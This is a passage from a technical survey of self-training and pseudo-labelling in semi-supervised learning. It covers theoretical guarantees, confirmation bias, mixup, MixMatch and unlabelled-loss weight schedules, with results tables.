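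Their guarantee for semi-supervised learning makes three demands. Fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in every class may be wrong. The classes must expand by a factor above 3, for sets as large as the errors in the worst class. And only a small fraction $\mu$ of images may have an image of another class within reach of a permitted alteration. The classifier must then minimize a weighted sum of two quantities: how often it disagrees with the pseudo-labels, and how often its prediction changes somewhere in $\mathcal{B}(x)$. Under these conditions its true error is at most

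$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{(pseudo-label error)} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu ,$$

where $c$ is now the expansion factor or one divided by the error rate in the worst class, whichever is smaller. At $c = 3$ the first coefficient equals 1 and the bound promises no gain. With $\mu = 0$ and the same error rate in every class, the bound gives:

| Pseudo-label error | Bound if classes expand by a factor of 6 | Bound with unlimited expansion |
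|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Halving the initial error from 20% to 10% cuts the guaranteed bound on the final error by more than half. At an initial error of 30%, the guaranteed improvement is small however well connected the classes are.

The proof makes the outvoting in the cat example precise. Suppose 10% of pseudo-labels are wrong, the classes expand by a factor of 6, and a perfectly consistent classifier repeats the wrong pseudo-label on 3% of all images. The neighbours of those images within their own classes make up at least 18% of the data. At most 10% of the data have wrong pseudo-labels, so at least 8% are neighbours with correct ones. Because the classifier is consistent, it gives these neighbours the same wrong answers and so disagrees with their pseudo-labels. It also disagrees with the pseudo-labels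 on the 7% of images where it corrected an error, for a total of at least 15%. The true classifier disagrees on only 10%, so the wrong classifier isn't the minimizer. The same argument rules out repeated errors on more than 2% of images. New errors on correctly labelled images are also limited to 2%, which gives the 4% in the table.

Wei and colleagues also cover training without labels. In that setting, the classes need only expand by a factor above 1, but each predicted class must be common enough, since otherwise the classifier could satisfy the consistency term by giving every input the same answer. The classifier also recovers the groups without their names, so it may swap cats and dogs.

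### How far the guarantee reaches

Expansion is a property of the whole distribution of possible images. A training set doesn't have it, because its images lie so far apart that hardly any are neighbours. To show that the assumption is plausible, Wei and colleagues used an image generator as a stand-in for the full distribution. They searched its entire output and found correctly classified neighbours for misclassified images. The nearest of 100,000 training images were much further away. Correcting mistakes therefore relies on the network generalizing between its training images, as networks often do. Wei and colleagues also give bounds on the number of examples this takes.

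The theorem describes the objective's best solution, which training may not find. It also assumes that pseudo-labels stay fixed, whereas FixMatch makes new ones at every step. This difference seems to matter in language models. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that labels from a fixed earlier version of the model kept training stable, while labels refreshed during training increasingly rewarded agreement on wrong answers. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) also identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause of collapse in such training.

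Wei and colleagues' 2020 theorem requires a classifier that gives the same answer throughout $\mathcal{B}(x)$ for most images. Ordinary networks don't achieve this, because a deliberately chosen tiny change can usually flip their answer. Lang and colleagues' newer bounds require only that most inputs get the same answer as most of their neighbours. They also allow inputs without a pseudo-label. Applied directly to that case, the 2020 theorem requires pseudo-labels on at least two thirds of the inputs, and a confidence threshold of 0.95 may leave far fewer, especially early in training.

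In the newer bounds, too, correction depends on the model that learns from the pseudo-labels, usually called the student. It happens when the student cannot fit the wrong labels without making other errors. Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a crude labelling rule: a review is positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse holds, and otherwise unlabelled. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on those two and reproduce the rule exactly. Their student was a linear classifier on top of sentence representations from a pretrained language model, which makes that harder. These are its worst results from five training runs:

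| Reviews | Error of the rule | Error of the student | Measured expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 0.85 |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 0.50 |

Lang and colleagues define their expansion factor differently, so the last column isn't comparable with the factor of 3 above. The student corrected most of the rule's errors on negative reviews but none overall on positive ones, where the expansion was lower and the rule was wrong a third of the time. Their bound, 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones, predicted both outcomes. On reviews where neither word appeared more often than the other, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. These results come from one dataset and one kind of student, and Lang and colleagues call their experiments limited in scope.

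Two later works extend these results but still require expansion. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces expansion to inputs that contain both a pattern the weaker labelling model can use and a harder one that only the student can learn. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) generalizes the 2020 theorem to errors weighted by class, so that mistakes on rare classes can count for more, and again requires an expansion factor above 3.

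### When the data change gradually

Expansion concerns unlabelled data from the same source as the labelled data. A model in use often receives data that drift away from its training set, and errors can then accumulate over many rounds. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied photographs of American high school seniors taken between 1905 and 1973. A network trained to predict gender from the oldest 2,000 photographs was 98% accurate on other photographs from the same years but only 75% accurate on the newest 2,000. Self-training directly on the newest photographs raised this to 77%. Self-training through the years in order, with relabelling and retraining at each stage, raised it to 84%.

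A classifier with a margin, a gap between its boundary and most of the data, still labels most points correctly after a shift smaller than that gap. Retraining on those labels restores the margin, so the process can repeat. Let $r$ be the size of the shift as a fraction of the margin. Kumar and colleagues prove that one stage multiplies the loss by at most $2/(1-r)$, plus a term that shrinks with more unlabelled data and a term for how well any classifier can do on the new data. Because the factor is never below 2, a starting loss of 1% gives a bound above 50% by the sixth stage, even with unlimited data and tiny shifts.

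Kumar and colleagues justify this pessimism with a sequence of shifts in which the loss doubles every two stages, even with unlimited unlabelled data. If the data don't shift, the loss grows at most in proportion to the number of rounds, though a single round can still double it. For two spherical Gaussian clouds that move slowly, a good starting classifier stays optimal throughout.

Measured results were much better than the worst case. In a test with 2,000 handwritten digits, rotated by three degrees at each of twenty stages, self-training reached a final accuracy of 93.1%, against 28.3% for the original classifier. Removing dropout and batch normalization, two techniques that limit overfitting, cut accuracy to 55.7%. With ten times as many digits, accuracy was 87.4% with these techniques and 55.1% without them. More labels normally make such techniques less necessary, but they serve a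 different purpose in self-training, because an unrestricted model already fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly and training on them doesn't change it.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a gradual change without intermediate images, mixing growing numbers of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees into the upright ones. Accuracy on the rotated digits was 33.5%, about the same as with direct self-training on them (33.0%), compared with 87.9% for gradual rotation. The mixture contained no digits at angles such as 30 degrees to connect the upright digits with the heavily rotated ones.

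Later work has looked for better bounds. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) reanalysed the same algorithm, and *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) derived a bound based on how sharply the loss rises around the solution and listed ways to tighten it.

### Misleading features

Systematic errors often come from a feature that happens to match the label in the labelled data. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* tests what happens when that match disappears in the unlabelled data. Colour matched the digit 95% of the time in its labelled images and was random in its unlabelled ones. Entropy minimization raised accuracy on the randomly coloured digits from 82% to 91%. When colour matched the digit 97% of the time in the labelled data, the starting classifier relied more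 on colour and had an accuracy of only 72%, and entropy minimization lowered it to the 67% mentioned in the previous section.

Because of the shape of the entropy curve, entropy minimization reduces the weight on a misleading feature when the right feature already makes the model confident, and increases it when the model is undecided. Suppose a model sorts digits into two classes, and colour, the misleading feature, adds 1 to the log-odds or subtracts 1 from them, equally often. If the digit's shape alone gives log-odds of 3, the average entropy is 0.228 nats with the colour effect and 0.191 without it, so training can lower the entropy by reducing the weight on colour. If the shape gives log-odds of 0, the average is 0.582 with the colour effect and 0.693 without it, so training increases the weight on colour.

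High initial accuracy doesn't guarantee that self-training will correct its mistakes. If most predictions are correct and extremely confident, their gradients nearly vanish, and a small minority of uncertain examples can determine the direction of training. An example at 0.9999 confidence has an entropy gradient of 0.0009, so one example at 0.55 outweighs about fifty of them. The proof in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* therefore assumes clusters of examples that spread smoothly from moderate to high confidence. It also assumes a starting classifier that is fairly accurate and doesn't rely too heavily on the misleading feature. Under these assumptions, the weight on that feature shrinks toward zero.

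Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a strong pretrained model that learns from a weaker model's pseudo-labels. Some examples belong to a minority in which the usual pattern fails, such as cows photographed in a desert. If the minority's share is the same in the weaker model's labelled data as in the unlabelled data, the strong model becomes more accurate than the weaker one, given enough pseudo-labels. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink as the squared difference grows, and it can vanish even with unlimited unlabelled data.

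For the coloured digits, the mismatch between labelled and unlabelled data let training remove the misleading feature. This may be because the digit classifier's targets changed with every step, while Liu and colleagues' student fits the fixed answers of a separate teacher. Their remedy is to retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. It gave consistent gains over ten pairs of models, mainly where the shares differed widely.

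### Which conditions can be checked without labels

Most of these guarantees depend on facts about the true classes, and unlabelled data can confirm few of them.

| Condition | Check without labels |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring inputs get the same prediction | Yes, by altering inputs and comparing predictions |
| The starting classifier has low entropy on the new data | Yes, but its accuracy remains unknown |
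| Fewer than a third of pseudo-labels are wrong in each class | No |
| Each class expands, and few neighbours differ in true class | No |
| Each class shifts by little from stage to stage | Partly: a large shift in the inputs can refute it |
| The minority has equal shares in both datasets | Only if the inputs reveal who belongs to it |

Lang and colleagues show that a finite sample is enough to estimate expansion, but their estimate uses the true labels to tell correct from wrong pseudo-labels. It also needs a way to find neighbours, and they used paraphrases of the reviews written by a language model. Finding the set that expands least is computationally intractable to do exactly in general, so they trained many students on different samples and took the lowest expansion.

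The snow group shows why no test on unlabelled data alone can determine whether pseudo-labels are right. If those ten photographs showed dogs, the inputs, the pseudo-labels and the model's confidence would all be the same, but nine of the ten pseudo-labels would be right. A few labelled examples can determine it. Ruling out, with 95% confidence, that a third or more of a class's pseudo-labels are wrong takes at least eight randomly chosen labelled examples of that class that were not used in training, and the pseudo-labels must match all eight. For a hundred classes that is 800 labels, more than many semi-supervised experiments use for training.

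## What is the evidence for confirmation bias, and what reduces it?

In confirmation bias, a model's initially wrong predictions stay wrong and grow more certain during training. Researchers can check for this directly on benchmark datasets, which include the true labels of the images treated as unlabelled, but they seldom have. More often they change the training method in a way that should weaken the bias, find that the error falls, and conclude that the bias was to blame. This is weaker evidence, because most such changes could also help a network for other reasons.

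### A teacher that changes slowly

Tarvainen and Valpola used the term in 2017 for a model that learns from its own faulty targets, and argued that better targets would reduce the hazard. Their method, Mean Teacher, keeps two copies of the network. The student learns by gradient descent. After each step, the teacher's weights $\theta'$ move a little toward the student's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t .$$

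With $\alpha$ = 0.99, the influence of any one version of the student halves every 69 steps, and with $\alpha$ = 0.999 it halves every 693 steps. Tarvainen and Valpola used the lower value early in training, when the student improves quickly and its old weights are poor, and the higher value later. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and number of labels | Error, labels only | Error, Π-model | Error, Mean Teacher |
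|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 250 | 27.77% | 9.69% | 4.35% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 12.32% | 4.95% | 3.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 46.43% | 27.36% | 21.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 20.66% | 13.20% | 12.31% |

Tarvainen and Valpola tested every model with averaged weights, including the Π-model, so Mean Teacher's gain over the Π-model comes from training on the teacher's targets and not merely from averaging the weights at the end. The gain is largest when labels are scarce and disappears when every image has a label. Both results are consistent with the idea that wrong targets reduce accuracy. But Tarvainen and Valpola did not track wrong predictions during training, and their paper illustrates the bias only with a sketch of a curve fitted to two labelled points and one unlabelled point.

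A running average of the student's weights can't correct an error that the student has held for thousands of steps. This may be why Mean Teacher does less well on harder data with very few labels. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019) reran Mean Teacher and the Π-model in one codebase for *MixMatch*. On SVHN with 250 labels, Mean Teacher had an error rate of 6.45%, against 17.65% for the Π-model. On CIFAR-10, the error rates were 17.32% and 31.53% with 1,000 labels, but both were about 42% with 500 labels.

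### Measuring certainty on wrong predictions

Arazo and colleagues measured the network's certainty directly. They started with plain self-training, updating the soft labels after each pass through the data. The first labels came from a network trained for ten passes on the labelled images alone. Besides the entropy term, the loss included a class-balance term to keep the network from giving every image the same class.

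After each pass $t$, they took the $M_t$ images that the network got wrong and computed

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{M_t}\sum_{m=1}^{M_t}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\ln h_c(x_m),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $h_c(x_m)$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ for image $x_m$. This is the cross-entropy between an even spread over the classes and the prediction, so it grows as the prediction moves away from an even spread. With ten classes, a prediction of 10% for each gives 2.30. A prediction of 55% for one class and 5% for each of the others gives 2.76, and one of 91% and 1% gives 4.15.

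In plain self-training on CIFAR-10, $r_t$ rose sharply during training. This is direct evidence for half of the claim, that the network becomes more confident in its wrong answers. But $r_t$ is an average over the remaining mistakes, so it can rise simply because the network corrects its low-confidence mistakes and keeps the confident ones. Very small probabilities also dominate it, so a network that splits its prediction evenly between two classes and gives each of the other eight 0.01% scores 7.5, far above the 91% prediction, even though it is undecided between the two. Networks trained on true hard labels become overconfident too, so part of the rise might occur without any pseudo-labels.

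Nor does $r_t$ track how many predictions are wrong. Arazo and colleagues compared plain self-training with two changes, mixup and a minimum of 16 labelled images in each batch of 100. With 500 labels, mixup alone and mixup with the minimum gave almost the same $r_t$, but the errors on held-out images were far apart:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
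|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

The first row shows that the results of plain self-training depend heavily on the starting point. A network trained on only the 500 labelled images had a test error of 43.64%, so plain self-training on tens of thousands of additional images probably increased the error. This comparison is rough because the labels-only network also had dropout and extra image distortions. With 4,000 labels, plain self-training cut the error from 19.26% to 11.40%. The guarantee of Wei and colleagues requires that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class be wrong. On average, the labels-only error is above that level with 500 labels and below it with 4,000. The condition is sufficient but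 not necessary, and with both changes in place, the 500-label network still reached 13.68%.

### Labelled images in every batch

Requiring a minimum number of labelled images in each batch gives them more weight in the loss. Plain self-training draws batches at random, so labelled and unlabelled images count in proportion to their numbers. With 500 labels, a minimum of 16 raises the labelled share of a batch from about 1% to 16%. With 4,000 labels, a random batch already holds about nine labelled images, which explains why the minimum then makes little difference.

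They preferred repeating the labelled images to giving the labelled loss a larger weight, because repetition produces more frequent updates toward the true labels instead of larger ones. More repetition isn't always better, though. With mixup and 500 labels, the error was 13.14% with a minimum of 8 labelled images per batch, 14.58% with 32, and 19.40% with 64. At 64, each batch has room for only 36 unlabelled images, and the same 500 labelled images repeat many times.

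This change can be explained without a theory of overconfidence. The network is now trained on true labels more often, and they correct its wrong predictions. The 17-point drop in error shows that the pseudo-labels had too much influence, which is how Tarvainen and Valpola originally described the problem.

### Mixup

Mixup comes from ordinary supervised learning, where Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *mixup*. It trains a network on weighted averages of two examples:

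$$\tilde x = \delta\,x_p + (1-\delta)\,x_q, \qquad \tilde y = \delta\,y_p + (1-\delta)\,y_q .$$

For each pair, the method draws the proportion $\delta$, between 0 and 1, from a Beta($a$, $a$) distribution. With $a$ = 1, every proportion is equally likely. Larger values of $a$ make mixtures near half and half more likely, and smaller values make it more likely that one image dominates.

Suppose the first image is an unlabelled photograph with the pseudo-label (0.9 cat, 0.1 dog), the second is a labelled dog, and $\delta$ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the first image and 50 in the second gets 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155. The mixed label is (0.63, 0.37). A network that predicts (0.63, 0.37) for the mixed image has a loss of 0.66. A network that predicts cat with 99% confidence has a loss of 1.71, because it gives almost no probability to the dog in the image.

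Mixup therefore penalizes confident predictions on mixed images. This also makes predictions on unmixed images less confident, because a network can't change its predictions arbitrarily fast between an image and a mixture that is 95% that image. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) shows the effect in a model with one input, where 25% of the examples at $x = -1$ and 75% of those at $x = 1$ are positive. Logistic regression without mixup fits these shares exactly, with a slope of ln 3. Between the two points, the average label of the mixtures follows a straight line, but the model's predictions follow an S-shaped curve that is further from 50%. At $x = 0.5$, the model predicts 63.4% and the average mixed label is 62.5%. The mixup gradient therefore lowers the slope, which makes the predictions less confident.

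In this example, the prediction at $x = 1$ drops only from 75% to about 74.8%. The effect is larger with hard labels. If every example at 1 is positive and every example at −1 is negative, ordinary training has no best slope, so confidence keeps climbing toward 100%. With mixup and $a$ = 1, the best slope is about 3.5, which caps confidence near 97% for right and wrong predictions alike.

Mixup also makes wrong labels harder to memorize. To memorize one, a network has to reproduce it in mixtures with many partners and in many proportions. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing a share of the training labels with random ones. These are the test errors after the last pass through the data:

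| Labels replaced | Ordinary training | Dropout | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.6% | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 44.6% | 15.5% | 12.7% |
| 80% | 73.9% | 35.1% | 30.9% |

With 20% of the labels replaced, the ordinary network fitted all but 0.3% of the wrong labels, while the mixup network's predictions differed from 86% of them. The mixup networks used strong mixing, with $a$ at 8 or 32. On correctly labelled ImageNet photographs, Zhang and colleagues got gains only from weak mixing, with $a$ between 0.1 and 0.4, and with larger values the network could not fit the data. Arazo and colleagues found that stronger mixing also helped with pseudo-labels. With 500 labels, the error was 10.60% when $a$ was 4 and 13.68% when it was 1, but the difference nearly disappeared after they added dropout and more image distortion.

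This is good evidence that mixup helps a network resist random wrong labels. But a network's own mistakes tend to cluster, like the nine mislabelled cats in the snow, and mixup provides no way to distinguish such a consistent pattern from a true one.

### How far the repair depends on the network

Arazo and colleagues tuned their method on a 13-layer network with 3 million parameters, then tried it on two networks with shortcut connections that skip layers. One was a Wide ResNet with 1.5 million parameters, the usual choice in semi-supervised experiments, and the other was a residual network with 11 million. The method worked on all three with 4,000 labels. With 500 labels and both changes in place, the Wide ResNet had an error of 29.50%, about twice that of the others.

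| Setting, 500 labels | 13-layer network | Wide ResNet | Larger residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup and 16 labelled images per batch | 13.68% | 29.50% | 13.90% |
| The same with 10% dropout | 12.62% | 14.14% | 14.78% |
| The same with 30% dropout | 11.94% | 30.56% | 14.78% |
| The same with 10% dropout and colour distortion | 9.16% | 10.94% | 14.96% |

Arazo and colleagues attribute the Wide ResNet's failure to stronger confirmation bias, saying that it did not learn the labelled images properly but did fit the wrong pseudo-labels. Parameter count doesn't explain the failure, since the largest network was more robust than the smallest, and the middle-sized one did best. Dropout at 10% nearly eliminated the failure, but it returned with dropout at 30%. They chose among these settings using 5,000 validation labels, ten times as many as the network trained on.

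With 250 labels, the final method reached a test error of 9.37% on the 13-layer network but about 24% on the two residual networks, with a spread of about five points between runs. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because they come from the best epoch of each run.

These failures suggest that mixup reduces confirmation bias but does not always remove it. They also suggest that a network's design affects which mistakes it makes early and how easily it fits them.

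### Mixing and sharpening together

MixMatch combines mixup with other techniques. For each unlabelled image, the network makes predictions on two randomly altered copies. The method averages these predictions, then "sharpens" the average by squaring each probability and rescaling the results to sum to one. If the two predictions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the average is (0.75, 0.25) and the sharpened label is (0.9, 0.1). The method then shuffles the labelled and unlabelled images and mixes them in pairs, giving the first image in each pair the larger share so that the mixture can go into the same part of the loss, labelled or unlabelled, as that image. The unlabelled part uses the squared difference, which is bounded, so wrong labels affect it less than they would affect cross-entropy.

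On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, MixMatch reached an error of 11.08%, against 36.03% for the next best method at the time. Berthelot and colleagues then removed or changed one component at a time:

| Version | Error, 250 labels | Error, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.80% | 6.00% |
| No mixup | 39.11% | 10.97% |
| Mixup among labelled images only | 32.16% | 9.22% |
| Mixup among unlabelled images only | 12.35% | 6.83% |
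| No sharpening | 27.83% | 10.59% |
| One altered copy instead of two | 17.09% | 8.06% |
| Pseudo-labels from a running average of the weights | 11.86% | 6.47% |

Most of mixup's benefit comes from mixing the unlabelled images, whose pseudo-labels can be wrong. This supports the view that mixup counteracts bad pseudo-labels, since a general benefit to training should also appear when only labelled images are mixed. However, the labelled set is so small that mixing within it can't add much variety, so a general benefit might not show up there either.

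In MixMatch, sharpening raises the confidence of the targets and mixup lowers it, yet removing either one more than doubles the error with 250 labels. If mixup helped only by reducing overconfidence, removing sharpening should help too. The result fits better with mixup's other effect, which is to make individual labels hard to memorize. Using a slower teacher, as Tarvainen and Valpola proposed, did not improve MixMatch.

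### When lower confidence does harm

In *RegMixMatch* (2025), Han, Yuan and colleagues replaced FixMatch's ordinary training on unlabelled images with mixup, and test accuracy fell. FixMatch trains only on unlabelled images whose predictions pass a confidence threshold, usually 0.95, so anything that lowers confidence also removes training examples. With mixup, fewer predictions passed the threshold. The 97% confidence in the two-point example above is only just above 0.95. Arazo and colleagues used soft labels without a threshold, so lower confidence did not remove any examples.

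Han and colleagues found that mixup lowered both accuracy and "purity" in FixMatch. They define purity as the share of predictions above the confidence threshold, so a network that is confident in many wrong answers has high purity. These results therefore don't mean that the pseudo-labels above the threshold were less often correct.

Their remedy trains on both the ordinary images and the mixed ones, so every image the network is confident about appears in both forms. They require a confidence of 0.999 for the mixtures. They report that when this threshold was close to or below the one for ordinary images, the network was prone to strong confirmation bias early in training. On STL-10, a ten-class image set, training with only 40 labels gave an error of 15.56% with ordinary images alone, 15.78% with mixed images alone, and 11.74% with both.

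Han and colleagues also use images below the threshold, which FixMatch discards. In FixMatch, the network's top two guesses included the correct class more often than its predictions above the threshold were right. They therefore mix each uncertain image with a confident image of the class that the network predicts for it. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, but the prediction is (0.6 cat, 0.4 dog). If mixup pairs it in equal parts with a random partner, say a horse, the mixed label puts 0.3 on cat, though the picture contains no cat. If the partner is a confident cat, the label is (0.8 cat, 0.2 dog) for a picture that is half cat and half dog. The error in the label is the same in both cases, with 0.3 too much on cat and 0.3 too little on dog. The measured gain was also small. Replacing this step with ordinary mixup raised the error rate from 11.74% to 12.12%, and removing it raised the error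 rate to 12.30%.

### When the damage happens

If early mistakes feed into later targets, better pseudo-labels should help most at the start of training. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) tested this in *Training from a Better Start Point* on two crescents of points, using FlexMatch, a variant of FixMatch that adjusts its threshold for each class. The final pseudo-labels were almost equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class. With 2 per class, they were much less accurate and improved only slightly after the first 25 of 200 iterations.

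They then clustered the points by position, spread the few true labels within each cluster, and added these labels to the model's own for five epochs. They did this at the start of training in some runs, and a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through in others. Averaged over 20 runs, adding the labels at the start helped the most.

The design changes two things at once. Early in training, the clustering labels were mostly more accurate than the model's own, but they added less later because the model had improved. The result shows that good labels help most when the model's labels are poor, but it is weaker evidence on whether early errors become permanent. It also comes from two-dimensional toy data. Wen and colleagues gained an average of 7% over their baseline on four image benchmarks, and they also report beating the baseline with about a third of the training time. But their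 method combined better early labels with pretrained weights and a careful choice of which images to label.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite timing when the wrong labels stayed fixed. With half of the labels random, ordinary training reached a test error of 18.8% at its best point but 44.6% at the end, because the network fitted the wrong labels late, after the learning rate had dropped. In self-training, the labels change along with the network, so an early mistake can affect thousands of later targets, and there may be no good point at which to stop training.

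### Accuracy before and after self-training

A wrong prediction is evidence of confirmation bias only if the network wouldn't have made it without self-training. *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) separates these errors from the rest by measuring the share of images in each class that get a wrong pseudo-label. The errors of a classifier trained only on the labelled images are the "data bias", which comes from having few labels and from whatever the network learned beforehand. Any additional errors after self-training are the "training bias", which corresponds to confirmation bias. Final error rates reflect both biases, as does pseudo-label accuracy at the end of training, the measure that Wen and colleagues used.

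Chen and colleagues tested FixMatch on CIFAR-100, with four labels per class and a network pretrained on ImageNet. FixMatch raised average accuracy from 48.2% to 53.1%, but the effect varied by class. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 80% on some classes and fell from 15% to 0% on others. On the twenty worst classes, FixMatch averaged 1.0%. It produced pseudo-labels for more than 70% of the unlabelled images on average, and the accuracy of those labels kept falling, to below 60%.

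Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing confirmation bias itself, because it uses true labels to compare the same kind of network before and after it learns from its own predictions. Harder images passing the threshold as training goes on could partly explain the falling accuracy of the pseudo-labels, but not the classes that went to zero. The gain in the average hides this damage. When the network had been pretrained without labels, FixMatch ended below the labels-only baseline on two of eleven datasets.

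To reduce confirmation bias, Chen and colleagues propose changing the classifier head, the last part of a network, which turns its internal features into class scores. In FixMatch, one head both produces the pseudo-labels and learns from them. Chen and colleagues use two heads on top of shared features. The main head produces the pseudo-labels but learns only from the true labels. The second head learns from the pseudo-labels only to improve the features, and is discarded after training. Wrong pseudo-labels can still affect the main head through the features, but they no longer train it directly. This change alone raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 53.1% to 60.6%. Two heads that exchanged pseudo-labels and learned from each other reached only 53.4%, so a second head isn't enough if both still learn from pseudo-labels.

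Tarvainen and Valpola tried something similar in 2017, giving the network one output for classification and another for consistency, with an adjustable penalty for differences between the two. A moderate penalty worked about as well as a single output and removed the need to raise the consistency weight slowly. A weak penalty did badly, probably because the consistency output's targets then had hardly any connection to the true labels. In Chen and colleagues' design, the head that supplies the targets always learns from true labels. *ProMix* (2022) uses the same kind of extra head for datasets with some wrong labels, and also drops it after training.

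The larger gain came from a third head, which learns to classify the labelled images correctly while disagreeing as much as possible with the pseudo-labels on the unlabelled ones. It represents the worst classifier that the few labels would permit. Training then adjusts the features until even this head agrees with the pseudo-labels, which pushes unlabelled images away from the class boundaries. Accuracy rose to 70.4%, and training took 7% longer. Because this step relies on the current pseudo-labels, it would also separate images cleanly along a wrong boundary. In these tests, however, pseudo-label accuracy stayed above 70%.

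The full method also improved four other self-training methods, with larger gains when there were fewer labels. For Mean Teacher, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 62.7% with 400 labels and from 67.0% to 70.7% with 1,000. For FixMatch, accuracy rose by 17.3 points with 400 labels and 7.8 with 1,000.

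## How are the unlabelled weight and the confidence threshold set?

The unlabelled weight $\lambda$ and the confidence threshold $\tau$ control how much a network's own predictions influence its training. If the predictions have too much influence, the network trains on its early mistakes, and if they have too little, it gains nothing from the unlabelled data. Most methods before 2019 relied on the weight and raised it on a schedule, while many later ones keep it fixed and rely on the threshold.

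### Raising the weight slowly

Lee used a schedule with three stages. If $t$ counts the passes through the data, the weight is

$$\lambda(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < 100 \\ 3\,\dfrac{t-100}{500} & 100 \le t < 600 \\ 3 & t \ge 600 \end{cases}$$

In Lee's schedule, the network learns from true labels only for the first 100 passes. The unlabelled weight then rises, reaching 0.6 at pass 200 and 1.5 at pass 350. If the network has already trained on the images without labels, the weight rises from pass 200 to pass 800 instead. Lee chose a middle course because too high a weight disturbs training even on the labelled data, while too low a weight wastes the unlabelled data.

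Each part of the loss is an average, so a weight of 3 makes the unlabelled digits, as a group, count three times as much as the labelled ones. With 600 labelled digits and about 60,000 unlabelled ones, each labelled digit still counts about 33 times as much as each unlabelled one.

The snow photographs from the section on self-training show why a slow rise can help. With nine wrong pseudo-labels, one right one and one labelled cat in the group, the probability of cat settles at

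$$\frac{10/\lambda + 1}{10/\lambda + 10}.$$

This is above one half when $\lambda$ is below 1.25, a value that Lee's schedule reaches at about pass 308. Before then, relabelling changes all ten photographs' labels to cat, and the later weight of 3 does no harm. With a weight of 3 from the start, the probability of cat settles at 0.325 and all ten labels stay wrong. The schedule would not help a group that has no labelled photograph.

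Laine and Aila raised the weight along a curve during the first 80 of 300 passes:

$$w = w_{\max}\,\frac{M}{N}\,\exp\!\big[-5(1-T)^2\big],$$

where $T$ goes from 0 to 1 over the 80 passes, $M$ is the number of labelled images and $N$ the number of all images. The weight is at 6% of its maximum after 20 passes, 29% after 40 and 73% after 60. They raised the learning rate along the same curve, so the whole network also changes slowly at first.

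The factor $M/N$, which is small when labels are scarce, mostly cancels because Laine and Aila divide the labelled loss by the size of the whole batch, including the unlabelled images, which shrinks that loss by about the same factor. In the form of the general objective from the first section, their Π-model has $\lambda$ = 100. This is much larger than Lee's 3, but it multiplies squared differences, which are small. If two predictions over ten classes differ by 0.3 on two of the classes, the loss is (0.09 + 0.09)/10 = 0.018, or 1.8 after weighting. By comparison, the loss on a labelled image is 2.3 if the network gives every class the same probability. Weights from papers that use different losses are therefore not comparable.

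The weight also reflects how far the labels can be trusted. In one test, Laine and Aila replaced a share of the SVHN labels with random ones and trained with temporal ensembling, a variant of the Π-model whose targets are averages of the network's predictions from earlier passes. They raised $w_{\max}$ from its usual 30 to 300 when up to 20% of the labels were random, and to 3,000 when half or more were. With half of the labels random, the network lost almost no accuracy, and with 80% random it still classified over 90% of the digits correctly. A very large weight on the network's own predictions helped here because the random errors were scattered and the correct labels still outnumbered any single wrong one in each class.

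Lee's paper and Laine and Aila's paper both describe the schedule as very important, but neither reports the error for a constant weight. The main evidence is Laine and Aila's remark that raising the weight quickly left the network in a useless state. In their early tests with 250 SVHN labels, training also tended to "explode" during a slow rise, until they changed an optimizer setting.

### Two weights that pull against each other

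Arazo and colleagues measured how much the choice of weights matters. They varied the weights on the two terms that they add to the pseudo-label loss, the entropy term and the class-balance term, which is a subject of the next section. They trained the 13-layer network on CIFAR-10 with mixup and at least 16 labelled images per batch, and tried four values for each weight. Each cell gives the validation error with 500 labels and then with 4,000:

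| Class-balance weight | Entropy weight 0.1 | Entropy weight 0.4 | Entropy weight 0.8 | Entropy weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.94% / 7.22% | 29.64% / 6.88% | 60.76% / 7.74% | 83.96% / 33.98% |
| 0.4 | 20.92% / 7.18% | 12.88% / 6.96% | 17.62% / 7.18% | 38.40% / 8.82% |
| 0.8 | 23.50% / 7.24% | 13.68% / 6.90% | 14.72% / 7.18% | 25.92% / 8.78% |
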